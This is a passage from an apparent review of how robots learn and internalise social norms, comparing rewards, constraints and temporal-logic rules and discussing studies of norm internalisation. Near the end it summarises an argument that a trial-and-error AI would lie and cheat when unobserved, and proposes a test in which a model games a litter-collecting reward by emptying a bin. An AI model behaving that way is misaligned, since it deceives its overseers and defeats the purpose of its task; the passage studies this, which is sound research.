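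A few more visitors could correct the mistake if the robot had considered the custom as a possibility. Suppose it initially gives the custom a probability of 0.001, and a visitor stands a bottle beside the bin with probability 0.9 if the custom exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each visitor who does so multiplies the odds that the custom exists by nine, so its probability rises to 0.42 after three visitors and 0.87 after four. If the custom isn't among the robot's hypotheses, its probability stays at zero however many people follow it, and the robot goes on putting their bottles in the bin.

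To avoid this, the robot should reserve some probability for customs it has never heard of. It could also leave the first few bottles where they are, since it can still put them in the bin later but would struggle to get them out again.

Models do make this kind of mistake, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it took other agents' regular pauses in *NormGym* for queueing.

EgoNormia and RobotEQ-Video can't show how often this would happen with real local customs. EgoNormia's videos cover a range of cultures, but everyone who decided on the right answers was from the United States, so a model could lose marks for correctly recognising a custom from elsewhere. RobotEQ-Video avoids this mismatch by using only Chinese judges and videos of Chinese people, but Che and colleagues leave comparisons between cultures to future work.

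## Storing a norm as a reward, a constraint or a rule

A robot that has inferred a norm has to store it in a form that can guide its plans. For example, a robot that has learned the norm "put your litter in a bin" might be delivering a parcel across a park with an empty crisp packet in its gripper.

Engineers can store the norm as a reward, so that dropping the packet lowers the robot's score. They can store it as a constraint, so that the robot discards any plan that involves dropping the packet. Or they can store it as an explicit rule, written in a formal language, about who must do what and when. If a bin is close by, the robot behaves the same way in all three cases. The format matters when following the norm takes a lot of effort, or when the right action depends on what happened earlier.

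### A norm with a price

As a reward, the norm is one quantity among others:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + w\,R_{\text{norm}}(s,a)$$

The weight *w* sets how much the norm counts relative to the task, so the robot will break the norm if it gains enough by doing so. With the earlier figures of 10 points for a binned packet and a loss of 1 point per step, it will walk six steps to a bin but not twelve. It will also drop the packet if the walk would lose it a 20-point bonus for delivering the parcel on time.

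Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated shopper, for whom a trinket priced at $30 is worth $60. The penalty for getting caught stealing it is 100. Buying the trinket gains the shopper 30, while stealing it gains, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that chance is below 30%. A robot that inferred its reward function from this shopper would learn to shoplift.

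A huge penalty can also stop a robot from doing its task. If a robot loses 1,000 points for dropping a packet, and the wind blows away one in every hundred that it picks up, it loses an average of 10 points per pick-up. A robot that gets 5 points for clearing a packet would then leave all the litter where it is.

A robot is sometimes right to sacrifice one goal for another. It should drop the packet, for example, if it needs its gripper to pull a child out of the pond. But someone has to decide how much each goal counts, and demonstrations may not reveal this. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a robot in a simulated burning warehouse. Its official goal was to spend time on a particular tile, which stood for a job such as putting out the fire. Lost workers also wandered the warehouse, and the robot could rescue them by reaching them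 in time.

People gave ten demonstrations in which they mostly headed for the workers and ignored the tile. The algorithm learned a reward *f* from these and combined it with the reward for the goal, *r*₀. Leaving aside a term that keeps the robot's behaviour varied, the robot maximised the total of

$$\lambda f(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,r_0(s,a)$$

With λ = 0.1, it rescued workers and still spent time on the tile. The demonstrators had ignored the tile, so their behaviour could not show how much firefighting a rescue was worth. That trade-off depended on λ, which was not learned from them.

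### Norms that depend on the situation

One fixed weight per norm is often too simple. A waiter should approach guests who want a drink and keep away from those who don't, and guests change their minds. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give each norm its own reward, and learn from demonstrations how much each one should count in a given context *c*:

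$$R(s,c) = \sum_{k} \varphi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

The weights φ add up to 1. In one simulation, a robot waiter crosses a party on its way to the kitchen. Each of five guests either wants service or doesn't, which gives 32 possible contexts. A conventional learner would treat every combination of position and context as a separate state. The computation in a training step grows with the square of the number of states, so the contexts would multiply it by 1,024. Using six separate rewards, one for each guest and one for the kitchen, multiplies it only by six. In the experiments, this method's running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while that of three standard methods grew exponentially.

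The method assumes that the robot's own actions don't change the context. This would be false for a litter robot in a park where visitors are expected to use the bin until it is full and then take their litter home, because the robot helps to fill the bin.

### A limit on what the robot may do

A constraint has no price. The robot looks for the best policy among those that keep within a limit:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

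Here *C* is the expected number of violations and *d* is the number allowed. If *d* is zero, no bonus for delivering a parcel on time can make dropping the packet acceptable. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot on a grid of nine squares with two possible goals. A norm forbids the nearer goal, which may also carry the higher reward, so the robot learns to go to the farther one.

Many norms forbid actions rather than require them, which makes them well suited to constraints. A ban on littering leaves a visitor free to do almost anything else, whereas a reward function ranks all his options. But some norms require help, such as stopping for someone who is hurt. Engineers could rewrite this as a ban on walking past injured people, but a robot could then comply by avoiding places where people often get hurt.

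A strict limit can also leave the robot with no acceptable plan. If it can catch a falling toddler only by dropping the packet, every available action breaks a norm. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe an earlier remedy that gives each norm a weight. When norms conflict, the robot suspends the ones with the smallest total weight for as short a time as possible. The robot can then weigh norms against each other, but still can't break one to earn the parcel bonus.

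### Inferring limits from what people avoid

Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts with a reward for the task people are doing. The robot then infers constraints that explain why they passed up plans that would have earned a higher reward.

A common version assumes that people are noisily rational within the limits. If *C* is a set of limits and τ is a plan that they allow, the probability that someone follows τ is

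$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

Plans that break a limit have a probability of zero. Because probabilities must sum to one, each new limit that rules out plans makes the remaining ones more probable. The limits that best explain the data are therefore those that exclude plans people would otherwise have been likely to follow but never did.

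Suppose a visitor with an empty packet can drop it (a score of 0), put it in a bin (−1), take it home (−2) or bury it (−5). With β = 1 and no bans, he drops it with probability 0.66 and buries it with probability 0.004. If ten visitors pass and nobody drops or buries a packet, the robot has strong evidence of a ban on dropping, because the chance that all ten would refrain if dropping were allowed is about 1 in 52,000. It has almost no evidence of a ban on burying, because the chance that nobody would bury a packet even if burying were allowed is 96%.

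Like other methods that rely on what people avoid, this one can infer a ban when people are only avoiding a hidden drawback, such as midges on the path by the pond. The strict version also drops a ban as soon as one visitor breaks it, but versions that allow a few violations, with *d* above zero, can keep the ban.

### Forbidding whatever nobody did

Scheutz and Little use a much simpler method that treats every action nobody took as forbidden. The robot records an action as obligatory if all the demonstrators took it in a given state, and as permitted if only some of them did. It then learns its task by trial and error, using only the permitted and obligatory actions.

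Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the robot had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had recorded an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 places where it might have to choose one. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas a robot without these constraints took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. They also report that their robot never broke a norm, while an ordinary learner early in training could break more than 50 in a single attempt at a full shopping trip.

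These results depend on favourable conditions. The demonstrators were trained programs rather than people, and every action had its intended effect. If something pushed the robot into a place that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no basis for choosing an action. According to the paper, an "obligation" may also be only the best route.

A limit that refers only to the robot's position would also let it leave without paying, because customers who have paid walk out through the same exit. Scheutz and Little deal with this by keeping a separate set of constraints for each stage of the trip. Their second program compares trips to find what they have in common. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave, in that order.

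The result is more general than a list of moves, and a robot could use it in another shop. But it mixes the norm with the task, because the program records both paying and putting food in the basket as obligations. Shoppers owe the shop payment, but they put food in the basket because that is what they came to do.

### Two histories with the same ending

An explicit rule can state an order of events directly. *Linear temporal logic* adds a few operators to ordinary logic for this purpose, including **G** ("always, from now on"), **F** ("at some point") and **U** ("until"). A rule that whoever drops a packet must pick it up before leaving the park could be written

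$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{drop} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{leave}\;\,\mathbf{U}\;\,\text{pick up})\big)$$

This rule means that whenever the agent drops a packet, it does not leave until it has picked the packet up. A reward defined on the current state can't express this rule, as two histories show.

| Time | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| 11:58 | A man drops a packet on the path | The wind blows a packet onto the path |
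| 11:59 | He stops to look at his phone | He walks up and stops to look at his phone |
| Noon | He is standing beside the packet | He is standing beside the packet |
| May he leave it there? | No | Yes |

At noon, the man and the packet are in the same places in both histories, so the state is the same. A reward *R*(*s*, *a*) therefore gives picking up the packet the same score in both histories, and likewise walking away. If picking it up scores higher, the man has to clear up the packet even when the wind brought it, and if walking away scores higher, he can leave it even when it is his own litter.

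Arnold and colleagues give a more abstract example with three states, which works like a robot patrolling a path between two gates. At the halfway point, the robot has to continue towards the gate it didn't come from. Every reward function on states and actions has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Such a policy always heads for the same gate from the halfway point, so it is wrong for one of the two directions of travel.

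The remedy is to record the relevant history in the state. The litter rule needs only one extra entry, which switches on when the man drops a packet and off when he picks it up. A program can derive the necessary entries from a temporal-logic rule and add them to the robot's description of the park. The robot can then use ordinary planning methods.

### Norm inference against inverse reinforcement learning

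Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that to solve the problem with an extra entry and keep using rewards, engineers would have to know which facts about the past matter, which is nearly the same as already knowing the norm. Recording everything isn't practical. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the past multiply the number of states by about a million, and a robot that stored its whole history would never be in the same state twice.

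Their alternative, *norm inference*, searches for a rule in temporal logic and adds the memory the rule needs. It favours short rules that the demonstrators satisfy much better than random behaviour would. This comparison excludes rules that are hard to break, such as a ban on flying over the pond.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's latest signal was a yes. At each step, the patient had a 10% chance of signaling yes and a 10% chance of signaling no. A program that followed the rule gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the robot trained on these demonstrations did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

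The result is weaker evidence about memory than it seems. The state in this test includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so the robot could have obeyed the rule by repeating its previous choice until the next signal. But the learned reward scored only states, and the robot's next state depended only on its action and chance. Such a reward can't favour giving care in one state and withholding it in another. A reward that also scored actions could have taught the robot to repeat its previous choice.

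Kasenberg and colleagues argue that norm inference could in principle find the consent rule, but they expect the search to take a long time and did not run it on the same problem. They did test it on demonstrators that had no norms and maximised random rewards on a grid of 16 squares. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred rules collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. So norm inference can produce useful behaviour even when there is no norm to find, but the robot may then report a rule that nobody was following.

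### Whose packet it is, and what the rule is for

A packet on the grass is litter only if its owner has abandoned it, and it may look identical to one whose owner is coming back. A rule can include this condition, as in "if the owner has abandoned it, put it in a bin", but the robot still has to work out who owns what. Guo and colleagues hope to add ownership to their method, and cite earlier work on robots that learn ownership and its norms.

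A robot can also follow the wording of a norm but miss its purpose. If the constraint forbids leaving packets on the ground, the easiest permitted plan may be to leave them on a bench. If engineers ban that too, the robot may push them into a hedge. Conversely, different acts can satisfy the same norm. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, two people see someone in pain, and one calls a nurse while the other rushes over and holds the person's hand.

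Storing the purpose, a clean park, along with the rule would help the robot infer that the bench is no better a place for the packet than the ground. The purpose can't replace the rule, though, because only the rule specifies that the man who dropped the packet should pick it up.

### Whether explicit norms beat imitation

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that machines need explicit norms because copying people isn't enough. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing, and recorded 3,456 encounters. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50, while a collision left the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

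By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the researchers arrived at three principles:

- **The outcome should soon be predictable.** A neural network estimated the chances that the pedestrian would go first, that the vehicle would, or that they would collide. In good encounters, one outcome quickly became much more likely than the others.
- **One player should press ahead while the other gives way.** The researchers scored each player's behaviour as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (yielding). In good encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
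- **The player with the advantage should go first.** This may be the one who is closer or faster. The vehicle should also be more assertive, because it loses less in a collision.

They put these three principles into a language model's instructions. The model was too slow to play encounters that last about six seconds, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions, and 24 new people played against the network. They trained other versions of the network to copy the model under different instructions. The paper reports how far the three-principle version beat each alternative, so all the versions can be compared with human pairs.

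| Instructions to the language model | Combined score of both players, compared with human pairs |
|---|---|
| A description of the game only | Roughly 60% lower |
| Predict the other player's next move first | 5% lower |
| Put avoiding collisions before crossing first | 28% higher |
| Follow the three principles | 43% higher |

The network's human partners gained more from the principles than the network did. The published figures imply that the network averaged about 52 points and its partners about 68, while people who played one another averaged about 42 each.

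In a separate test of imitation, Yang and colleagues trained four networks on the human recordings and had them play against the other programs. None did as well as the network with the three principles. The one trained only on the best encounters did worst of the four, probably because its training data contained no recoveries from a bad start, another case of compounding errors.

These results don't show that a stored rule beats imitation. The networks that copied people never played against people, so the 43% lead is over human pairs, not over those networks. The winning network was also an imitator, since it had learned by behaviour cloning from a language model. It received only positions, speeds, timings and its role. The test therefore compares imitating people with imitating a model that had better instructions.

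That model also had more information than the others, because its instructions included running values for the players' angles and the uncertainty of the outcome. An instruction to be careful was enough to produce most of the gain over human pairs. A collision brings the combined score to −250, while an encounter without one scores at most 150, so any player that avoids collisions will do well.

The principles worked at least as well when the researchers turned them into rewards and used these to train a network by trial and error. This network scored highest of all the programs, though it probably helped that it started as a copy of human players and then practised against programs like those it later met. A network trained the same way on the task's rewards alone did well for itself but worse for its partners. So the evidence supports the content of the principles more than any particular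 way of storing them.

The experiment does support learning from failures as well as successes, because the researchers found the principles by comparing good encounters with bad ones.

It is less clear that the three principles are social norms. They describe what led to high scores in this game, where players had no way to show disapproval. Under the third principle, the vehicle should press ahead because the pedestrian has more to lose. On a real street, many people would say the driver ought to give way for that same reason.

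## From knowing a norm to following it

A robot can correctly store the norm of picking up litter and still walk past a crisp packet, because it also needs a reason to follow the norm. People follow norms for different reasons, and those reasons affect whether they still pick up litter when nobody else is around.

### Four ways of relating to a norm

An agent can know that a norm exists without following it. A tourist may be sure that people here pick up litter, and expect a scolding if he doesn't, but not care. A second visitor complies to avoid the scolding. A third complies by habit, after picking up litter so often that seeing it triggers the movement. A fourth has internalised the norm, so she complies even when she expects no sanction. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, describe internalisation as a shift from enforcement by other people's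 sanctions to enforcement mostly by the agent itself.

Suppose that picking up a packet costs 2 in effort, and that a reprimand for walking past costs 5. A visitor who weighs these up picks up the packet if

$$v + 5p > c$$

where *c* is the effort, *p* is the chance that somebody sees and reprimands her, and *v* is the value she puts on compliance itself. If she only fears reprimands, *v* is zero and she complies when *p* exceeds 0.4. If she values compliance at 3, she picks up the packet even when *p* is zero, because 3 is more than 2.

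Intermediate values of *v* are also possible. A visitor with *v* = 1 complies when the chance of a reprimand exceeds 0.2, so she needs some watching, but less than someone who only fears reprimands. *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) likewise treats internalisation as a matter of degree.

### A test for telling them apart

On an ordinary day, when they can expect a reprimand about half the time, the last three visitors all pick up the packet. They behave differently from one another when nobody can see them, when picking it up takes more effort, or when other people stop complying.

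| | Ordinary day (*c* = 2, *p* = 0.5) | Nobody can see | The effort rises to 4 | Others stop complying and stop objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only knows the norm | Walks past | Walks past | Walks past | Walks past |
| Fears reprimands | Picks it up | Walks past | Walks past | Walks past |
| Acts from habit | Picks it up | Picks it up | Picks it up, at least at first | Picks it up, at least at first |
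| Values compliance at 3 | Picks it up | Picks it up | Picks it up | Depends on why she values it |

Habit and internalisation look alike in most of the table, but a larger rise in effort can separate them. If the effort rises to 6, the visitor who values compliance walks past, because 3 + 2.5 is less than 6, while the habitual one bends down before noticing that her back hurts. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) gives the example of Victorian children who learned to stand whenever an adult entered the room. With repetition, standing became a reflex, and a child told to stay seated would have found it hard to obey.

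The last column depends on what kind of norm the visitor has internalised. Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it. Someone who has internalised a norm of this kind may pick up litter in an empty park but stop once everyone else has stopped, whereas someone who thinks littering is wrong whatever others do will carry on. So if the visitor stops when others do, that is poor evidence that she was only afraid of a scolding.

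Another sign is how an agent treats people who break the norm. Heyes describes economic games in which people who had been exposed to institutions that effectively punished meanness gave more to others, but were no more likely to punish mean players themselves. She takes this to suggest that the institutions had trained people to give without teaching them that giving is right.

The unobserved test is difficult to run on people. In laboratory games, players pay to punish someone who has cheated a third person, even when everyone is anonymous. In more natural settings, Western adults seldom do so when nobody is watching. Heyes suggests that players in the laboratory partly want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. Her point concerns punishment, but the same doubt applies to experiments in which anonymous players share money fairly.

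Most people probably have mixed motives for following norms. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone has internalised a norm by how much their compliance varies with outside rewards.

### Where a pure imitator falls

A robot trained only by behaviour cloning doesn't weigh effort against reprimands, so it gives its demonstrators' answers on the test. It therefore fits none of the four rows.

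Suppose half of the visitors the robot copied fear reprimands and half value compliance. They all pick up packets when the park is busy, but only half of them do when it is empty. The robot learns the same pattern, so in an empty park it leaves half of the packets it finds, although a reprimand would do it no harm. If the engineers had recorded only visitors who knew a camera was running, the robot would pick up every packet and appear to have internalised the norm.

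If a worn joint made bending drain the robot's battery, the robot would bend as often as before, because the recordings it learned from contain nothing about its battery. That makes it most like the visitor who acts from habit. But her habit grew out of what happened when she complied and may fade if the consequences change, whereas the robot's policy stays the same until somebody retrains it.

### From a belief to a goal

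Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, built a software agent that can move from one of these states to another. They call it EMIL-I-A, the "I" standing for "internalizer", because it extends an earlier agent called EMIL-A. In the park, it would go through these steps:

1. It comes to believe that there is a norm of picking up litter.
2. It comes to believe that the norm applies to agents like itself.
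3. It expects a sanction for walking past, compares the costs and benefits, and forms the goal of complying.
4. It keeps that goal without the expected sanction, because it believes there is a norm.

The first two beliefs are necessary for compliance but not sufficient. The litter robot couldn't get the second belief from watching people. Internalisation happens at the fourth step, when the goal stops depending on a sanction.

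A norm can also turn into an ordinary goal. In the paper's example, a smoker quits because of a norm and finds a few days later that food tastes better. He now has his own reason not to smoke, which he would still have if everyone else stopped caring about smoke.

Following a norm to avoid punishment can also become a routine. A driver at a red light works out whether the time saved is worth the risk of a fine. After getting the same answer often enough, he stops calculating and just brakes. A visitor who feared reprimands could form a habit in the same way. At *p* = 0.5, she finds each time that 2.5 is more than 2, until she no longer bothers to check. If the benches then emptied for good, she would keep picking up packets out of fear of reprimands, even though nobody was left to give them.

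Andrighetto and colleagues count such routines as a form of internalisation but want the agent to be able to interrupt them. The driver has to go through a red light if a police officer waves him on. A litter robot would need the same ability so that it could leave a trail of packets laid for a treasure hunt in place.

How deeply an agent internalises a norm depends partly on the norm's *salience*, meaning how active and important it seems in the group. Frequent punishment and widespread compliance both raise salience. The agent is also more likely to internalise a norm that fits its existing goals, or one that addresses problems that often come up when there is no time to think. *Punish and Voice* models human players who can contribute to a common pot, combining salience with self-interest. It finds that punishment increases cooperation more when it comes with a message about the norm.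 A fine for littering might work better if the park keeper also said what people here expect.

Andrighetto and colleagues tested their agent in a simulation where pairs of agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Some agents started with a norm of cooperating and punished those who broke it. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and report satisfactory results in sustaining cooperation. However, they had designed the steps by which a belief becomes a goal, so the simulation shows what internalisation could do for a group, but not whether an agent would internalise a norm without those steps.

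### Learning to punish as the group does

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents no list of norms and no procedure for adopting them. The agents share a world and can "zap" one another, and each learns of every time one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a database in which cars record who honked at whom.

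Each agent uses these records to train a *classifier*, a neural network Ψ that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would disapprove. The agent then gets an extra reward that depends on whether it punishes in line with the group:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap} \end{cases}$$

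In the main experiments, β was twice α, so a misplaced zap cost more than a well-placed one earned.

This formula does not reward compliance, but agents learn to comply to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark lasts takes away 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps. An agent can therefore enforce a norm without having internalised it. A litter robot built this way would scold litterers because people in the park do, but would pick up packets only to avoid being scolded.

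In one of the two test games, agents eat and plant berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half of the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can spot a freeloader later. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate round his mouth. The colour change also means that an agent gains little by misbehaving where nobody can see.

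With the extra reward, the most common colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average, and the agents collected more in total than ordinary learners did. They also did better in the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The amount of zapping didn't fall in either game, so the gains must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped.

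The group could settle on a colour that none of its members preferred, because the extra reward strengthens whatever pattern of punishment arises first. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue berries early on, for example, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved.

In variants of the pollution game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than those with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the group's returns rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once everybody avoided an act, nobody was punished for it, and the classifiers stopped labelling it as wrong. Savarimuthu's simulated park visitors similarly dropped norms for lack of recent sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing each classifier after 50 million steps, but a robot with a frozen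 classifier would be unable to detect that a norm had changed.

### How a pointless rule can help

Practising a useless norm can also help a group learn to uphold a useful one. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied agents that forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. Agents avoided the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those that ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further.

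In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), there are 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats it, and from then on every berry is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one was to blame. A punishment comes much sooner, so the agent can connect it to the right berry.

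When an agent breaks a taboo, the others see it change colour, which marks it as a violator. An agent that punishes another loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents have to learn all of this from raw pixels, including how to aim.

The extra taboo gives agents more practice. If they ate at random, one berry in 24 would break a taboo when there was only one, and one in 12 when there were two. Punishing someone for eating the harmless berry takes the same skills as punishing someone for eating the poisonous one, and agents lose little by giving up one harmless kind of berry when there are so many others. In the 2020 version, the second taboo made learning faster and more stable, and the advantage appeared in the middle stages of training.

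By the same logic, a park whose visitors also objected when someone didn't tap the lid of the bin would give a newcomer more reprimands to learn from. But the result depends on two things the researchers supplied. The environment marked every violation, so agents never had to work out the rules. It also rewarded agents for punishing, whereas park visitors get no such reward for scolding a litterer.

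These agents also had no built-in preference for following norms. If the punishments stopped, their trained policies might keep them from eating the harmless berry for a while, as a habit would, but with further learning they would have a strong incentive to start eating it.

The 2020 paper also gives a human example of why following a rule can be beneficial even if nobody understands it. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize, and generally explain this only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. A cook who dropped the custom because she saw no point in it could fall ill long afterwards without connecting her illness to the change.

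### Whether a learner needs a wish for approval

Psychologists disagree about how people come to care about norms. In 2006, Sripada and Stich proposed that people inherit mental mechanisms specifically for norms, with one that detects norms and another that stores them and motivates people to follow them and punish violations. Heyes argues that general learning accounts for the early stages, and that people learn the rest from their culture.

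On Heyes's account, a Victorian child first stands up because adults smile when she does. The feeling of standing up keeps coming with their attention, until the feeling itself becomes rewarding and she no longer needs the smiles. She has internalised the norm by the same process that teaches an animal to like the sound that comes before food. Later, through conversation, children learn to think about what others expect of them and to interpret vague unease as guilt or shame. Heyes describes these emotions as forms of self-punishment, which make compliance depend less on other people.

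Some of Heyes's evidence comes from brain studies. When people learn that others share their opinion of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds as it does to food or money. These studies may show only how people learn what is common in a group, but Heyes argues that people don't separate what is common from what the group demands. When children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another and said things like "that's not allowed".

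She also offers another reading of the experiments in which three-year-olds corrected a puppet. Children may protest because the puppet's action is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar events are unpleasant. Familiarity alone can't explain why they protested less after an accident, so Heyes adds that adults have rewarded children for copying in the past, particularly when the adult acted without hesitation. She proposes two tests. If she is right, making the puppet's action equally familiar should reduce the protests, and rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does should reverse them.

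*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, questions her account of what counts as following a norm. Female fruit flies copy one another's choice of mates, which produces local traditions. If conformity learned from others were enough, the flies would have norms, and so would a robot that cloned the behaviour of park visitors. Heyes partly answers this, because she counts behaviour as compliance only to the extent that it matches what the group enforces or says.

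Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts more weight on innate drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers a hypothetical AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, by trial and error from a built-in reward function. By default, he expects it to lie and cheat whenever doing so benefits it. He attributes people's better behaviour largely to what he calls *Approval Reward*, the good feeling of believing that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. Over time, this makes people proud of being a certain sort of person, and they come to follow norms because of that pride. Programmers would have to write something similar into the machine's reward function.

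The two positions are closer than they seem. Heyes accepts that people inherit an unusual sensitivity to social rewards, and the Victorian child in her example already enjoys smiles. A robot gets no reward from a smile unless its designers make smiles count as one. So even if Heyes is right that people have no inherited machinery for norms, engineers who wanted a robot to internalise norms the way she describes would still have to build in a sensitivity to social rewards.

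Byrnes is unsure how far a wish for approval would go. He writes that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. If shame counts as a loss of 500 to a visitor, she picks up the packet whenever the chance of exposure is above 1 in 250. In the unobserved test, she would seem to have internalised the norm in any park where she couldn't quite rule out a witness. A very capable AI might be able to rule one out, and then nothing would stop it from breaking the norm. But Byrnes also points out that people care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, who will never catch them.

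Others object that innate drives explain too little. For most of history, people lived beside slaves without much concern, though they had the same instincts as people today. On this view, much of what is best in today's morality came from culture and argument, and a machine could learn it from the same sources. Byrnes answers that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, especially from people they admire.

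### What the dispute predicts for an imitator

These views lead to different expectations for a machine trained only to imitate. Heyes doesn't discuss such machines, but her account implies that one could reproduce what people do and say about litter without finding compliance rewarding, because it has never received social rewards, such as smiles, for complying. Further training with such rewards might change that, without any special module for norms. If culture accounts for most of people's ability to apply norms, a machine that has learned from enough human writing should already apply them sensibly in new situations.

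Byrnes thinks today's language models behave tolerably mainly because they learned by imitating people. He expects the effect of imitation to weaken as developers rely more on trial and error, which rewards whatever gets the task done.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether agents need a built-in social motive to follow the norms they learn. The results in *NormAct* suggest that learning from culture doesn't guarantee compliance, but the models may have failed to recognize that a norm applied rather than lacked a motive to follow it. Their training also wasn't limited to imitation. The experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues offer some support for building in a social motive, since agents with one did better than agents without. However, that motive was to punish along with the group, which is different from wanting its approval.

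Researchers could test this more directly by taking a model trained only on human behaviour and comparing how often it follows a norm with and without witnesses in the scene. They could then train it by trial and error to collect as much litter as possible, and repeat the comparison. If Byrnes is right, the model should become more likely to break other norms while collecting litter, for example by emptying a bin onto the grass to have more to collect.

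## Whose behaviour to learn from

The more reliably a robot follows what it has learned, the more it matters whom it learned from. Suppose 100 visitors to the park each come across litter, and 70 leave it on the grass while 30 put it in a bin. A robot that watched them all has to decide how to use these 100 demonstrations.

### Three ways to use 100 demonstrations

One robot copies the visitors in proportion, as behaviour cloning does, so it leaves 70% of the litter it finds. A second does whatever most visitors do, so it leaves all of it. A third gives each visitor *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and picks up litter with probability

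$$P(\text{pick up}) = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ who picked up}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} w_i}$$

If each visitor who picked up litter counts three times as much as one who didn't, the probability that the robot picks up a piece of litter is 90 / (90 + 70), or 0.56. If the visitors who didn't pick up litter are ignored, the robot picks up every piece.

Engineers still have to choose whose behaviour to learn from when the robot infers a reward function. If they fit a single noisily rational model to all 100 visitors, with β = 1, the estimated value of picking litter up rather than leaving it is ln(30/70), or about −0.85. The robot would conclude that visitors mildly prefer to leave litter. That may not be true of any visitor, if 30 of them care a good deal about the grass and the other 70 never think about it.

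Engineers can't decide how much weight to give each visitor's behaviour from the counts alone. They could favour the most successful visitors, but they would first have to define success, since someone who left the litter may have succeeded in getting to work on time. They could instead favour behaviour that bystanders approve of. The 70 may disapprove of what they did, as some drivers in the littering experiments probably did, but people can also approve of something unfair. Researchers have tried two other approaches, favouring members of a particular group and favouring people who share the learner's goals.

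### Learning from one cultural group

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a machine should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does. Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, says in I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* that children's values are more "caught" than "taught".

The researchers asked 300 adults in the United States to play a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Of these, 190 identified as white and 110 as Latino. Players had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they could. The player on the left had onions close to the stove, while the one on the right had to walk further and sometimes called for help. The player on the left could pass an onion across, but this took time away from making soup. Participants didn't know that the other player was a program.

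In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but modest. The standard deviations within the two groups were 0.28 and 0.21, much larger than the 0.10 difference between the averages. The published figures imply that the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations and that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing.

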